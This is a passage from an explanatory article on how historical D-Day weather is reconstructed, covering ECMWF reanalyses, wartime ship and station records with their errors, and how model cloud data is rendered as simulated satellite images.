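The broad pattern was correct, and conditions over Normandy on D-Day were fairly realistic, though the wind was too westerly. But the Atlantic storms lagged behind the real ones. At the time of the landings, the main low stretched from the west of Scotland to between Iceland and Norway, when it should have been over the North Sea. The cold front stalled and faded in the western Channel, whereas the real front cleared the Channel on the morning of 5 June.

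ECMWF did not say how much each shortcut contributed, but the unadjusted system is a plausible cause of the delay. If a system is set for a background error of 1 hPa when the true error is 2 hPa, it gives the good barometer in the worked example a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the analysis moves only to 1000 hPa. Over many cycles, corrections that are too small would leave a storm behind its true position.

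A satellite-style image made from the 2004 reconstruction would probably have looked as convincing as those released in 2026, even though it would have shown the cloud of a stalled front in the wrong place.

### The ERA-CLIM analyses of 2014

For the seventieth anniversary of D-Day, ECMWF had a system designed to reconstruct past weather. The EU-funded project ERA-CLIM had already produced a reanalysis of 1900 to 2010 using only surface pressure and winds at sea. A second reanalysis, covering the period from 1939, added readings from higher in the atmosphere and supplied the new D-Day analyses.

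The assimilation used a 2012–13 version of ECMWF's forecasting system on a grid of about 125 km, because a finer grid would have required too much computing over so many years. Each cycle lasted 24 hours from 09 UTC, twice the 12 hours ECMWF uses in routine forecasting. A longer cycle includes more readings for estimating each starting state, which helps when readings are scarce, but the model has to stay accurate for the whole day.

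The system adjusted its estimate of the atmosphere at 09 UTC on 5 June so that a forecast from then would fit the observations over the next 24 hours. Its analysis for midnight UTC at the start of 6 June therefore drew on observations from the nine hours after midnight. These later observations help reconstruct the weather, but using them would be unfair in a test of forecasting.

The team first ran an ensemble of ten assimilations with altered observations and sea temperatures to learn how much weight to give the real readings. It then made each analysis as a single run, one with the upper-air readings and one without.

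A grid of 125 km is too coarse for a useful picture of the clouds over the Channel. All five landing beaches lay along about 80 km of coast, less than the width of one grid box. So the team ran forecasts on a 16 km grid, starting from the midnight and noon analyses, and got more realistic wind and cloud. The cloud maps ECMWF published in 2014 were short forecasts of this kind. Their fine detail came from the model and the shape of the land and coast.

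The team had also tried running the whole assimilation at 16 km, but the results contained many small features that looked unrealistic. ECMWF suspected that wrong ship positions and conflicting readings from different ships were to blame. On a coarse grid, neighbouring readings average out much of the error from a bad one, but on a fine grid that error can produce a small false feature.

The underlying reanalysis was almost certainly ERA-PreSAT, although ECMWF's article on D-Day does not use that name. *The potential value of early (1939-1967) upper-air data in atmospheric climate reanalysis* (Hersbach et al., 2017) describes ERA-PreSAT as an experiment covering 1939 to 1967. It reports that the experiment's upper-air readings substantially improved forecasts for the northern hemisphere, compared with reanalyses that used only surface readings. Better forecasts are good evidence of better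 analyses, because a forecast that starts from a wrong state usually drifts from the truth sooner.

The experiment also had faults. *Results from ERA-preSAT* (Brönnimann, Haimberger and colleagues, 2015) reported that it had used some upper-air readings twice, once in their original form and once with corrections. In the worked example, entering the good barometer's reading twice would raise its weight from 0.8 to 0.89 without adding any information. The paper strongly recommended repeating the whole run. The duplication probably did little harm to the D-Day analyses, because they had very few upper-air readings near Europe to duplicate.

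### ERA5 reaches 1940

ERA5's record originally began in 1979. ECMWF added a preliminary extension back to 1950, then replaced it with a final version that starts in 1940. *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940* (Hersbach, 2023) announced the release of the earliest years on 7 March 2023.

ERA5 provides hourly data with a grid spacing of about 31 km and 137 levels, from the ground to far above the weather. It uses the same 2016 version of ECMWF's forecasting system for every year. This consistency matters most to climate scientists, who need to be sure that a trend isn't caused by a change of software. For D-Day, the main gains over the 2014 analyses are the finer grid and the newer model.

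| | 2004 attempt | ERA-CLIM, 2014 | ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | About 125 km | About 125 km, then 16 km for short forecasts | About 31 km |
| Forecasting system | ERA-40, slightly updated | 2012–13 version | 2016 version |
| Observations for June 1944 | One collection | Five collections, some upper-air | Surface, with probably little or no upper-air |
| Ensemble | None reported | Ten members, to set the weights | Ten members, to set the weights and show uncertainty |

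ERA5 may be worse in its upper-air data. Hersbach wrote that no upper-air observations were available before the mid-1940s, but the 2014 analyses used some for June 1944, and so did his own paper on ERA-PreSAT. He probably meant that none were ready for use in ERA5. However, Bell's timeline shows upper-air observations starting in 1938, so ERA5 may include a few for D-Day. If it has none, everything above the surface on 6 June comes from the model and from readings at ground or sea level.

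Surface pressure reflects the weight of all the air above, so a good model can estimate a lot about the upper winds from it. The 2014 team left out most of the upper-air readings that survive for western Europe, because nobody had yet digitised them, but its charts for about 5.5 km up still agreed well with those the Met Office drew at the time of D-Day.

Soci and colleagues (2024), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940 to 2022*, judged that ERA5 generally shows the weather systems over the northern hemisphere reliably from the early 1940s. This applies to the positions of highs, lows and fronts, but the edge of a cloud bank on a particular morning may still be off by more than 30 km.

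ECMWF also publishes the ten members, which give a rough idea of the uncertainty. They are coarser, at 63 km and every three hours (Hersbach 2023, *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*). If the 2026 pictures came from ERA5, Hawkins and the forecasters could have drawn ten versions of each one. Differences in the clouds between versions would have shown readers which parts of the sky the old readings left uncertain.

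### Which reanalysis did the 2026 pictures use?

The reanalysis behind the images was very likely ERA5, though neither the university nor ECMWF has confirmed this. ERA5 is current and hourly, and it was already in use for D-Day the same summer, when Copernicus published an article with views of 5 and 6 June 1944 from its ERA5-based Weather Replay app. MGM's *Copernicus*, the Turkish weather service's version of that article, adds that the app makes its pictures with largely the same tools used for ECMWF's routine forecasts.

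The university's press office seems to have read that article. Its remark that conditions were better than the day before but still short of what the planners had wanted closely follows the Copernicus text. The press office could have used the article for background whatever data the pictures were made from, so the similarity doesn't show which data those were.

The separate AI study is more persuasive. According to the University of Reading, the researchers used Copernicus Climate Change Service records for the actual weather on D-Day. Those records were presumably ERA5. The study's co-authors included Hawkins and Adrian Simmons, who wrote ECMWF's 2014 article on D-Day. If even Simmons had stopped using the 2014 analyses, Hawkins probably wouldn't have gone back to them for the pictures.

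The team may instead have run a short forecast from ERA5 on a finer grid, as ECMWF did in 2014, to get sharper clouds. The wording of the release is consistent with either method. If they did run a forecast, the smallest gaps in the cloud would come from a forecast that observations had not corrected at that scale, so they would deserve less confidence than the broad bands.

The choice between ERA5 and the 2014 analyses may not change the large-scale picture much. The Turkish version of the Copernicus article says that most of the 2014 findings still hold, despite better methods and additional observations. It gives no detailed comparison, and those findings probably concern the storm as a whole more than the clouds over one stretch of coast.

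### Will ERA6 cover D-Day?

The August pictures can't have come from ERA6, the successor to ERA5 that ECMWF has begun producing. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), the first batches will cover 2007 onwards and should appear towards the end of 2027.

ERA6 has a 14 km grid, more than twice as fine as ERA5's, and adds an ocean model. According to Bell's comparison, the reports of key variables available to ERA6 from the ground, ships and aircraft number between 1.5 times and more than twice as many as ERA5 had, but ECMWF won't know how many of them ERA6 can use until production is complete.

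ECMWF promises that ERA6 will cover the years from "at least 1950", which leaves out the war. That wording allows for an earlier start, but ERA5 did not reach the 1940s until about seven years after its launch. An ERA6 version of D-Day is therefore possible but probably years away, and ECMWF has not committed to making one.

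## Which weather records from June 1944 survive, and how good are they?

The University of Reading wrote only that the August pictures came from "old weather readings". For its 2014 analyses, ECMWF listed the databases it used and described several errors it found in them. ERA5 probably used later versions of some of the same databases, so the 2014 list is the best guide to the readings used for the pictures.

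### What observers measured

Observers at land stations read the barometer and thermometer at fixed hours and noted the wind, cloud and visibility. The Met Office gathered reports from Britain, Ireland and many foreign stations into its Daily Weather Report. Warship crews recorded the weather, usually every four hours, in the deck log, the ship's daily record.

To measure winds higher up, observers released pilot balloons, which rise at a known speed. They followed each balloon through a telescope and used its direction and angle to work out how far the wind was carrying it at each height. The method was inexpensive, but it gave no temperature or humidity, and it was least informative in overcast weather because observers lost the balloon once it entered cloud. Aircraft supplied some temperatures, and reconnaissance crews also took readings as they climbed and descended.

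A reanalysis can use these readings only after someone has typed them into a database. ECMWF used five collections in 2014. The International Surface Pressure Databank supplied pressure readings, and the International Comprehensive Ocean-Atmosphere Data Set (ICOADS) supplied reports from ships. The other three contained upper-air readings: one from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, one from the University of Bern, and one that the ERA-CLIM partners had recovered.

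The system apparently did not use observers' notes on cloud. Leaving them out makes its picture of the sky less accurate, but it also means the notes can serve as an independent check on the result.

### Where the readings run out

ECMWF mapped the readings available for the 24 hours from 09 UTC on 4 June. Pilot balloon readings were plentiful around Greenland and over the United States, especially along the east coast. The upper-air readings for western Europe were three sets of aircraft temperatures and the balloon ascents from Lisbon. There were no surface reports from occupied France.

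The central North Atlantic was also poorly covered. American balloons helped show what kind of air was heading out over the ocean, but farther out only scattered ship reports were available to correct the model. This gap probably matters for the second of the two lows in the D-Day forecast, which formed near Nova Scotia and had reached the waters south of Greenland by 6 June. ECMWF's reconstruction differed most from the chart in Stagg's book in that area.

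Surface pressure alone was enough to reconstruct the main storms. Welker and colleagues used a reanalysis whose only weather readings were of surface pressure, and its maps for 3 to 6 June agreed well with the Met Office's charts. Its 56 ensemble members differed little from one another. But on 3 June, the Met Office had drawn a weak low south of Iceland, heading for Britain, and the average of the 56 members showed only a hint of it, with no closed isobar. Such small, young lows over the ocean are the easiest to miss when readings are sparse.

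Coverage near the beaches was better than the lack of data over France suggests, because the invasion fleet carried barometers across the Channel. ECMWF could follow the ships in the data as they left south-west England on the morning of the 5th, moved up the Channel that afternoon and began crossing in the evening. Fewer reports came in around the time of the first landings, but many came from along the Normandy shore later on the 6th. German-occupied Jersey, about 90 km west of Omaha Beach, also had daytime readings. Before the fleet arrived, Jersey and the English coast were probably the closest regular sources, so the reconstruction should be more reliable near the beaches for the 6th than for the days before.

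Much more upper-air data survived on paper. Robert Bundgaard, one of the American forecasters, recalled forty years later that the coverage "was not as bad as thought". In 2014, ECMWF noted that archivists had scanned the British Daily Weather Report and its German counterpart, the *Täglicher Wetterbericht*, but that nobody had yet typed up their upper-air figures.

Stagg's own working charts are lost. The ones in his book are small copies of charts that the forecasters approved a week or two after the events. Stagg admitted that the charts his teams had used at the time must sometimes "have had little resemblance" to these later versions. These differences make the book's charts a weaker test of a reanalysis, though they don't affect the reanalysis itself. For 2 June, ECMWF's version of a low south-east of Greenland was much closer to a Met Office chart from the time than to the chart in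 Stagg's book.

### From a deck log to a database

The fleet's readings are available thanks to a British and American project to digitise the Royal Navy's wartime deck logs. According to ICOADS's *UK Royal Navy WW II Logs (by UK Met Office)*, the project photographed about 268,000 pages from some 8,000 logbooks, which yielded about 1.5 million weather reports. *Weather observations rescued from RN WW2 logs*, a web page about the project, puts the cost at about £1 million, or 12p for each of roughly 8 million readings.

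To save money, the organisers left out ships that had sailed only in British waters or the North Atlantic, because those areas already had the most observations. This was sensible for a project meant to fill gaps in the world's climate record, but it made the data less useful for studying D-Day. The organisers can't have applied the rule strictly to each month's log, since the database includes ships that spent June 1944 off Normandy or at anchor in Scotland.

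Two of the logs came from HMS Frobisher and HMS Hawkins, heavy cruisers that were to bombard the German shore defences. Both crews recorded the weather at 4 am ship's time (02 UTC) on 6 June, two and a half hours before the first landings on Omaha and Utah beaches. They gave the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the wind as a compass point and a Beaufort force, and the sky as "c", for cloudy. Frobisher's crew went to action stations at the same hour. Further down the page, the four-hourly weather entries appear among notes about the bombardment, passing landing craft and casualties.

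The typists copied these entries, and the Met Office converted them into a standard format. For example, the crew of the battleship HMS Anson recorded a wind of "NE by N", force 2, and a temperature of 51°F that morning. The direction becomes 34 degrees clockwise from north, and the temperature 10.6°C. Force 2 covers any wind from 4 to 7 mph, but the database requires a single speed, so the converted figure looks more precise than the crew's estimate was.

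Digitisation errors are common enough to matter. *UK Royal Navy (RN) WW II Logs and the Marine Data Bank*, another ICOADS page, reports keying errors in about 8% of the entries from an earlier digitisation of a different set of naval records, the meteorological logs. The errors occurred most often in the conversion from local time to UTC.

The original meteorological logs were better than the deck logs. Trained weather officers kept them on large warships, using precision instruments, and some officers pasted in wind measurements from balloons and temperature profiles from aircraft. But they usually took readings only at 8 am, noon and 6 pm, and did not normally observe in the dark. The typists who put these logs on punched cards had instructions to skip readings taken at anchor, and they didn't record the ship's name. The deck logs are therefore likely to be more useful for the hours before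 the landings.

### Ships in the wrong place

Frobisher's crew recorded the weather every four hours but the ship's position only every eight, so the digitisers had to estimate the position for the readings in between. Other logs gave only the name of a port or anchorage, which had to be found on a map. About 15% of the digitised reports have no latitude or longitude at all. ICOADS kept these, along with reports whose positions fell on land. Researchers can correct them later, but anyone running a reanalysis has to watch for them.

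ECMWF found several readings for 6 June that seemed to come from a ship well inland in Normandy, at 49°N on the Greenwich meridian. They belonged to HMS Argonaut, a light cruiser supporting the British landings on Gold Beach. According to its log, at 5 am the ship was at its "bombarding position", 49°27′N, 0°40′W, about 70 km from the position in the database. ECMWF did not explain the error, but somebody may have dropped the minutes from the true position, which would give exactly 49°N, 0°.

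Frobisher's positions were essentially correct for all of June except one 24-hour period. The latitude logged at 8 pm on 8 June was 49°26′N, but it became 48°26′N during digitisation, which moved the ship 111 km south. The digitisers had estimated the positions in between from the recorded ones, so the database shows the cruiser sailing steadily overland into Normandy from late on the 7th, then turning abruptly north for Portsmouth. This error came too late to affect a reconstruction of D-Day, but Argonaut's came early enough to do so.

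Neither error would necessarily do much damage. In the winds of 6 June, moving a barometer 70 km across the isobars would change its correct reading by roughly 1 hPa, no more than the error of many ships' barometers. The coarse grid of the 2014 analyses also limited the damage, though ERA5's finer grid limits it less.

### Thirteen vessels at Scapa Flow

The barometers were a bigger problem. ECMWF noticed that its reconstructed pressure for 09 UTC on 6 June, around the low in the North Sea, was several hPa higher than on either the British or the German chart. It looked at the readings from northern Scotland and found thirteen for the same place and hour, from twelve ships and a surfaced submarine in Scapa Flow, an anchorage in the Orkney Islands. The table gives the crews' log entries for 10 UTC, with pressures in inches of mercury converted to hPa.

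| Vessel | Pressure (hPa) | Change since 06 UTC (hPa) | Wind direction and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe | 1009.3 | +2.5 | NNW 4 |
| Indomitable | 1002 | −1.0 | W 2 |
| Khedive | 999.0 | +6.1 | N 5 |
| Trusty (submarine) | 998 | Not available | NE 2 |
| Anson | 996.8 | +3.0 | NE by N 2 |
| Kent | 996.3 | +5.2 | E 3 |
| Royalist | 996.3 | +2.1 | NE 3–4 |
| Duke of York | 996.0 | +5.1 | W 2 |
| Victorious | 995.2 | +2.7 | NNW 3 |
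| Jamaica | 990.7, 993.9 or 995.9 (hard to read) | Unclear | NNE 4 |
| Sheffield | 991 | +1.0 | NE 1 |
| Searcher | 990.5 | +5.1 | ENE 4–5 |
| Striker | 989.5 | +4.1 | NNE 4 |

The readings in the database differed by up to 24 hPa, partly because of a conversion error. Striker's crew had written 29.22 inches of mercury, which is 989.5 hPa, but the database had 985.3 hPa. Correcting this reduces the range to just under 20 hPa, and ECMWF's automatic correction for faulty barometers reduced it further, to 17.5 hPa.

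The weather can't explain a difference of that size, because Scapa Flow is only about 15 km across and the true pressure would have varied by a fraction of 1 hPa. Some of the barometers must have been badly adjusted. Others may have been high above the waterline, since pressure falls by about 1 hPa for every 8 metres of height. The deck logs contain little or no information about the instruments, so it is hard to tell which crews had corrected for height.

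ECMWF's system has a selection step for cases like this, and it picked the reading from HMS Anson. ECMWF did not explain the choice, but it was reasonable because Anson's 996.8 hPa was close to the median of the thirteen readings, 996.3 hPa. But the system then applied its correction for Anson's barometer, which raised the reading to 1000.5 hPa.

Readings from a nearby land station suggest that this made it worse. The Royal Naval Air Station at Hatston, on the main island of Orkney, reported 992.1 hPa at 07 UTC and 1001.5 hPa at 13 UTC. Its observer also noted that the pressure had risen by 5.9 hPa in the three hours before the second reading. The pressure at 10 UTC was therefore

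$$1001.5 - 5.9 = 995.6 \text{ hPa}$$

Anson's original reading was 1.2 hPa above this, and the corrected one was 4.9 hPa above. The system had presumably attributed to Anson's barometer an error that came at least partly from its own forecasts. Readings from a good land station nearby could have revealed the mistake, but Hatston's weren't in any of the five collections. The closest Scottish station ECMWF mentioned having was Aberdeen, nearly 200 km to the south.

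As a result, the North Sea low was too shallow on its northern side, which usually means weaker winds around it. The effect over Normandy, about 1,000 km away, was probably small, because readings from many British stations in between kept the estimated pressure there close to the true value. ERA5 may have handled the thirteen readings differently, but it probably had access to the same ones.

### The Faroe Islands logs

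Researchers recently found another set of readings from near the storm's path, in paper weather logs from the Faroe Islands, between Scotland and Iceland. Britain occupied the islands during the war, which is probably why the logs ended up in a Met Office archive. The 2026 AI study team digitised them to check the storm's strength. According to the University of Reading, the readings suggest that the storm may have been slightly stronger than current reconstructions show.

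The university gave no pressures, so it is unclear how much "slightly" means. Readings from one group of islands also can't show whether a reconstruction makes the whole storm too weak or puts its centre in slightly the wrong place. The finding is still plausible, because reanalyses tend to smooth out the deepest part of a low when there are few readings near the centre, and this low was exceptionally deep for the season. Stagg noted that as it crossed northern Scotland on the night of 4–5 June, the pressure fell to 976.8 hPa, the lowest recorded in the British Isles in any June of the twentieth century up to the time he wrote.

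In the Scapa Flow case, the reconstructed low also seems too weak, though that case concerns a different reanalysis and a later stage of the storm. If ERA5 does make the storm slightly too weak, the clearest effect would be on the wind. It would be much harder to say which way the cloud edge would move.

### Digitised since 2014, and still on paper

Around 2004, a company typed up most of the pressure readings from Hatston and the many other British stations in the Daily Weather Report. The Met Office paid for the work but never published the results, and people largely forgot about them. When ECMWF wrote about Hatston in 2014, it knew of no immediate plan to digitise the stations' readings.

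The digitised pressure readings were rediscovered after Ed Hawkins, who later helped make the D-Day pictures, gave a seminar in 2019 about digitising older Daily Weather Reports. Lisa Alexander, who was in the audience, remembered leading an earlier project to digitise the reports, and the files turned up on her old laptop. Hawkins, Alexander and Allan published 5.47 million readings in *Millions of digitized historical sea-level pressure observations rediscovered* (2022). The readings come from 160 places in Britain and Ireland and cover 1919 to 1960. About 70 to 80 stations have data for June 1944, mostly every three hours. The paper doesn't mention Hatston, but the station was in the Daily Weather Report, so its pressures are probably included.

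These readings are much more consistent than those from Scapa Flow. For Eskdalemuir, in southern Scotland, Hawkins and his co-authors compared the rediscovered figures with an existing digital copy and found only 35 differences in 10,790 readings. This comparison tests how accurately the readings were typed but not whether the barometer was accurate, and the team has not fully checked the data. Many of the three-hourly values also depend on a reported change in pressure, as in the Hatston calculation, so a wrong sign can cause a large error. During a storm in November 1928, someone apparently wrote −16 instead of +16 for Birmingham, which turned a pressure of 959 hPa into 991.

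The published ERA5 almost certainly doesn't include the rediscovered readings. In 2022, Hawkins and colleagues were still planning to submit them to the international databases and to test them in special runs of the ERA5 system. A new run for June 1944 could use them to estimate more precisely the pressure over Britain and Ireland and the speed of the cold front as it crossed towards the Channel. They would help less over the Atlantic or France.

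Other recent work has concentrated on different parts of the world. Teleti, Hawkins and Wood (2024), in *Digitizing weather observations from World War II US naval ship logbooks*, recovered hourly readings from more than 28,000 images of logbooks from the US Pacific Fleet. According to *Deck logs in The National Archives*, projects so far have digitised only a small fraction of the British deck logs. The logs of voyages in home waters that the wartime project skipped would be an obvious place to look for more readings from the Channel.

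Researchers should also be able to correct the errors ECMWF found. The project's online archive, oldweather's *RN-WW2*, has the figures as the typists first entered them and the code that converted them. The files are badly organised, but researchers could use them to find out whether a mistake such as Argonaut's wrong position arose in the typing or in the conversion.

The company typed up only the British and Irish stations' pressure readings from the Daily Weather Report. The rest of the report may be the most useful material still on paper for reconstructing the clouds. As of 2022, most of the other readings in the reports from 1919 to 1960, including all those from foreign stations, had not been digitised.

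## How can a computed atmosphere be made to look like a satellite photograph?

The observers' notes on cloud probably did not go into the reanalysis, so the clouds in the August pictures came from the weather model, which stores them as columns of numbers. A separate calculation, which can be done in more than one way, turns those numbers into something like a photograph.

### What the model stores about cloud

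ERA5 splits the air above each grid point into 137 layers. Each layer has a cloud cover (the fraction of the grid box that contains cloud) and separate amounts of liquid water and ice. MetaCentrum's *Pressure levels*, a guide to the data, also lists humidity and the mass of raindrops.

The water and ice amounts are averages over the whole grid box, including its clear parts, and are easy to misread. In *Planet Earth in reflected and polarized light*, Roccetti, Emde and colleagues (2025) used ERA5's clouds to compute how the Earth would look from the distance of the Moon. They found that in 2017 Emde's team had mistaken the averages in an older reanalysis for amounts inside the clouds and multiplied them by the cloud cover, which made the clouds much too thin.

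The model also doesn't record how the clouds in different layers line up. Suppose two neighbouring layers are each half covered. If the clouds sit exactly on top of each other, they hide 50% of the ground. If their positions are unrelated, they hide 75%. ECMWF's documentation gives a rule for values in between:

$$C = \alpha \max(a_1, a_2) + (1-\alpha)(a_1 + a_2 - a_1 a_2), \qquad \alpha = e^{-\Delta z / z_0}$$

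Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the cloud cover of the two layers, $C$ is their combined cover, $\Delta z$ is the distance between the layers, and $z_0$ is a length that depends on latitude. Over Normandy $z_0$ is about 1.7 km, so two half-covered layers 1 km apart hide about 61% of the ground. A different rule would give a slightly clearer or cloudier picture from the same weather.

### Two ways to draw it

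The simpler method is to shade the cloud cover directly. The scientists add up the cloud layers, give each point a shade between transparent and white, and lay the result over a map. This works at any hour and doesn't require calculating how light behaves. But a thin veil of ice cloud that covers a whole grid box comes out as white as a deep rain cloud, though it would barely show in a satellite photograph.

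The other method is to compute the radiation that would reach a satellite. The most common software for this is RTTOV, named after an instrument on later satellites in the TIROS series. According to *Learning Data-driven Surrogate and Correction Models for Satellite Observations* (2026), ECMWF, the Met Office and the French and German weather services use it.

ECMWF also uses RTTOV in data assimilation, where it serves as $h$ in the cost function for satellite measurements. No satellite measurements exist for 1944, so RTTOV could only help produce the image.

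### The visible-light case

In visible light, a cloud is bright because its droplets scatter sunlight back to space. How much comes back depends mainly on the cloud's optical depth, $\tau$, which measures how hard it is for light to pass straight through. Colorado State University's *Radiative Properties of Clouds* (2003), a set of course notes, gives

$$\tau = \frac{3W}{2\rho r_e}$$

where $W$ is the mass of cloud water above each square metre, $\rho$ is the density of water and $r_e$ is the effective radius of the droplets. For 100 g of water per square metre in droplets with a radius of 10 micrometres,

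$$\tau = \frac{3 \times 0.1}{2 \times 1000 \times 0.00001} = 15$$

At that depth, less than one part in a million of the light gets through without hitting a droplet. Most of the light that hits one keeps going roughly forwards. The asymmetry parameter, $g$, measures this tendency. It is 0 if droplets scatter light equally forwards and backwards, and 1 if all the light goes straight on. For water clouds it is usually between 0.8 and 0.85.

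Colorado State University's *Radiative Transfer Revisited* derives the reflected fraction, $R$, from a "two-stream" model, which tracks only the light going up and the light going down:

$$R = \frac{(1-g)\tau}{2 + (1-g)\tau} = \frac{0.15 \times 15}{2 + 0.15 \times 15} \approx 0.53$$

So the cloud reflects about 53% of the sunlight and lets the other 47% through, which is why an overcast day is grey and not black. The formula assumes that the cloud absorbs nothing, that the surface below is dark (which is roughly true of the sea) and that light arrives evenly from above.

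The calculated reflectance is fairly sensitive to details that nobody measured in 1944. The same cloud reflects 60% of the light if $g$ is 0.8, or 69% if the droplets are half the size. ERA5 has no observations of droplet size, so anyone drawing its clouds has to estimate it. Roccetti and colleagues did so partly from the wind speed and whether the cloud was over land or sea.

RTTOV's visible-light routine, MFASIS, is more elaborate. It reduces each column of air to a water cloud with an ice cloud above it, then finds the reflected light from eight numbers: the optical depth and particle size of each cloud, the brightness of the surface, and three angles describing the positions of the sun and satellite.

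Older versions look up the answer in a large table. Newer ones use a small neural network trained on slower, more exact calculations. According to *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026), the errors are typically below 0.01, or one percentage point of reflected light. If Hawkins and the forecasters used the newer version, a neural network helped produce the images, but it only replaced a calculation about light and did not change the weather shown.

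The surface also comes from a modern source. Lupu, Lopez and colleagues (2024) explained in *Simulation of top-of-the-atmosphere visible reflectances* that ECMWF takes the brightness of snow-free land from a monthly atlas based on satellite data for 2007. A D-Day picture made this way would therefore show the fields and towns of 2007 wherever there were gaps in the cloud.

### The infrared case

Forecasters usually display infrared pictures with cold surfaces in white and warm ones in dark shades, so a cloud's shade depends mostly on the temperature of its top.

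Even a thin water cloud hides the warmth below it. The 2003 Colorado State notes give the emissivity, $\varepsilon$, which is how strongly a cloud radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. For low water clouds, with $W$ in grams per square metre, it is roughly

$$\varepsilon = 1 - e^{-0.13W}$$

The table applies this formula and the visible-light ones to four clouds with 10-micrometre droplets.

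| Cloud water (g per square metre) | Optical depth | Sunlight reflected | Infrared emissivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 5% | 48% |
| 20 | 3 | 18% | 93% |
| 100 | 15 | 53% | Almost 100% |
| 400 | 60 | 82% | Almost 100% |

Above about 20 g per square metre, extra water makes a cloud much brighter in visible light but hardly changes it in infrared.

Low cloud shows up poorly in infrared pictures. If the sea is at 13°C and the air cools by 6.5°C per kilometre, a cloud top at 1 km is at 6.5°C and one at 9 km is at about −45°C. On an even scale of greys, the low cloud is only a ninth of the way from the shade of the sea to the shade of the high cloud, so it almost disappears. Lupu and colleagues warned forecasters that low cloud in winter may hardly show in infrared, while thin high cloud is much clearer in infrared than in visible light.

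### Which method did the team use in 2026?

Neither the University of Reading nor ECMWF has documented how the images were made, but the pictures for midnight and 3 am can't show real reflected sunlight, because the sun rose over Normandy at about 4 am UTC (6 am by the troops' watches).

ECMWF's visible simulator gets round this by treating the sun as directly overhead everywhere and at all times. Lupu, Geer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of RTTOV-14 in the ECMWF NWP system*, noted that this lets forecasters see cloud structures at night but means that clouds never cast shadows. The simulator also views every point from straight above, which no single satellite could do.

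Infrared would also work at midnight, but it seems less likely. The university described cloud across much of the Channel, and Stagg's forecast had put its base at 3,000 feet or lower. If its tops were also fairly low, an infrared-style picture would have shown it only faintly. The remaining options are visible light with an artificial sun, or plain shading of the cloud cover.

If the team chose visible light, it probably couldn't have taken finished images from ERA5, because ERA5 uses the 2016 version of ECMWF's forecasting system and ECMWF added the visible simulator to its forecasts in 2024. The team would have had to run RTTOV on ERA5's cloud data or make a new short forecast with a recent model. ECMWF's standard simulated images come every three hours, which fits the six pictures, but this is weak evidence of a connection because three-hour intervals are common in meteorology.

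### What happens to small gaps in the cloud?

ERA5's grid boxes are about 31 km across, so each covers nearly 1,000 square kilometres, and the five landing beaches together spanned less than three box widths. If a box is overcast except for a clear gap 10 km square, the gap takes up about a tenth of the box, and ERA5 stores a cloud cover of 90%. It doesn't store where the gap is, or whether it is one large gap or fifty small ones, so in a picture the cloud looks slightly thinner across the whole box.

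The grid can also distort brightness. If a box over the sea is half clear and half covered by the cloud in the worked example, the cloudy half reflects 53% of the sunlight and the sea almost none, so the true average is about 26%. But if the software spreads the cloud's water evenly across the box, the whole box has 50 g per square metre and reflects 36%. The picture then shows a continuous grey sheet that is too bright, where a pilot would have seen solid cloud and open water.

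RTTOV reduces this error by splitting each column into clear and cloudy parts, calculating the light from each and taking a weighted average. This corrects the brightness of the box, but the gap in the cloud still doesn't appear in the image.

Roccetti and colleagues went further by dividing each ERA5 column into many smaller ones and placing cloud in them at random, keeping the total water the same. This makes the cloud look patchy and natural, and it lowered the total reflected light in their simulations. But the positions of the holes in the cloud are random. There is no sign that the D-Day team used this method. If it had, viewers could easily have mistaken random holes for real ones.

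A weather model also needs several grid boxes to represent a feature properly, so the smallest break in the cloud that ERA5 could reliably place is probably closer to 100 km across than 31 km. If the pictures came straight from ERA5, the "small break in the cloud" that Hawkins described would be small only compared with the storm.

### The height of the cloud base

Pilots needed to know how high the cloud base was above the ground, because they had to fly beneath it to see their targets. Naval gunners needed to know it too, because they relied on aircraft to report where their shells were landing.

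A picture from above can't show how high the cloud base is. A sheet of cloud containing 100 g of water per square metre reflects 53% of sunlight whether its base is at 500 feet, as Stagg feared for 5 June, or at 3,000 feet. Infrared gives the temperature of the cloud top, which helps to estimate the top's height, but the cloud below could be a few hundred feet thick or several thousand.

Modern satellite pictures have the same limitation. *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of AI weather models over South Asia, checked cloud forecasts against images from an Indian satellite. The images show only cloud tops, so the paper could not accurately divide the observed cloud into low, middle and high.

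The reanalysis does contain an estimate of the cloud base. ECMWF's *Cloud related parameters* describes how the centre finds the base in its forecasts, by searching upwards through the model's layers for the lowest cloud. ERA5 includes cloud base as a ready-made product but, according to *Earth-o1* (2026), not cloud tops. Hawkins and the forecasters could have published a map of the base beside each picture. The map would have been less striking and its values uncertain, but readers would have learned more from it about whether the aircraft could do their work.

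### How closely do simulated images match real ones?

ECMWF has produced simulated satellite images since 2005. Forecasters compare them with real images from the same hour to see whether the model has misplaced a front or missed a bank of cloud. The EUMeTrain training guide *Real and simulated WV imagery* sorts the mismatches into displaced features, differences in structure and differences in shade. Simulated images of D-Day can't be checked this way because there are no satellite images from 1944.

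The best guide to the likely errors is how well the method works today. In *Validation of IFS+RTTOV/MFASIS 0.64-μm reflectances* (2022), Philippe Lopez and Marco Matricardi of ECMWF compared simulated visible images with images from four satellites for one winter month and one summer month. The simulated images came from short forecasts on a 9 km grid.

Outside the tropics, the correlation between simulated and real brightness was mostly above 0.6 (1 would be a perfect match). In the tropics, where clouds often grow from small, short-lived updraughts, it was usually below 0.2. At a correlation of 0.6, the simulation can show weather systems in roughly the right places, but it accounts for only 36% of the day-to-day variation in brightness at a given point.

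The match also gets worse as the forecast gets older. Correlations with the Japanese satellite's images fell by about 0.2 when Lopez and Matricardi used forecasts 15 hours old instead of 3 hours old. This suggests that most of the mismatch comes from misplaced clouds rather than from the calculation of light. Those forecasts started from millions of modern observations, including satellite data. A picture of 1944 relies on far fewer readings and probably a coarser grid, so it should match the real sky less well.

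Average brightness is easier to get right than position. In *Assessment of FCI data onboard Meteosat-12 at ECMWF*, Lupu, Villeneuve and colleagues (2025) compared a month of simulated images with those from two European satellites, after averaging the real ones over areas about 80 km across. The differences were almost evenly balanced between too bright and too dark. But an area that size would cover the whole landing front, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy over individual beaches. ECMWF's forecasters have also noticed that the simulator makes some low clouds and some thunderstorms too dark.

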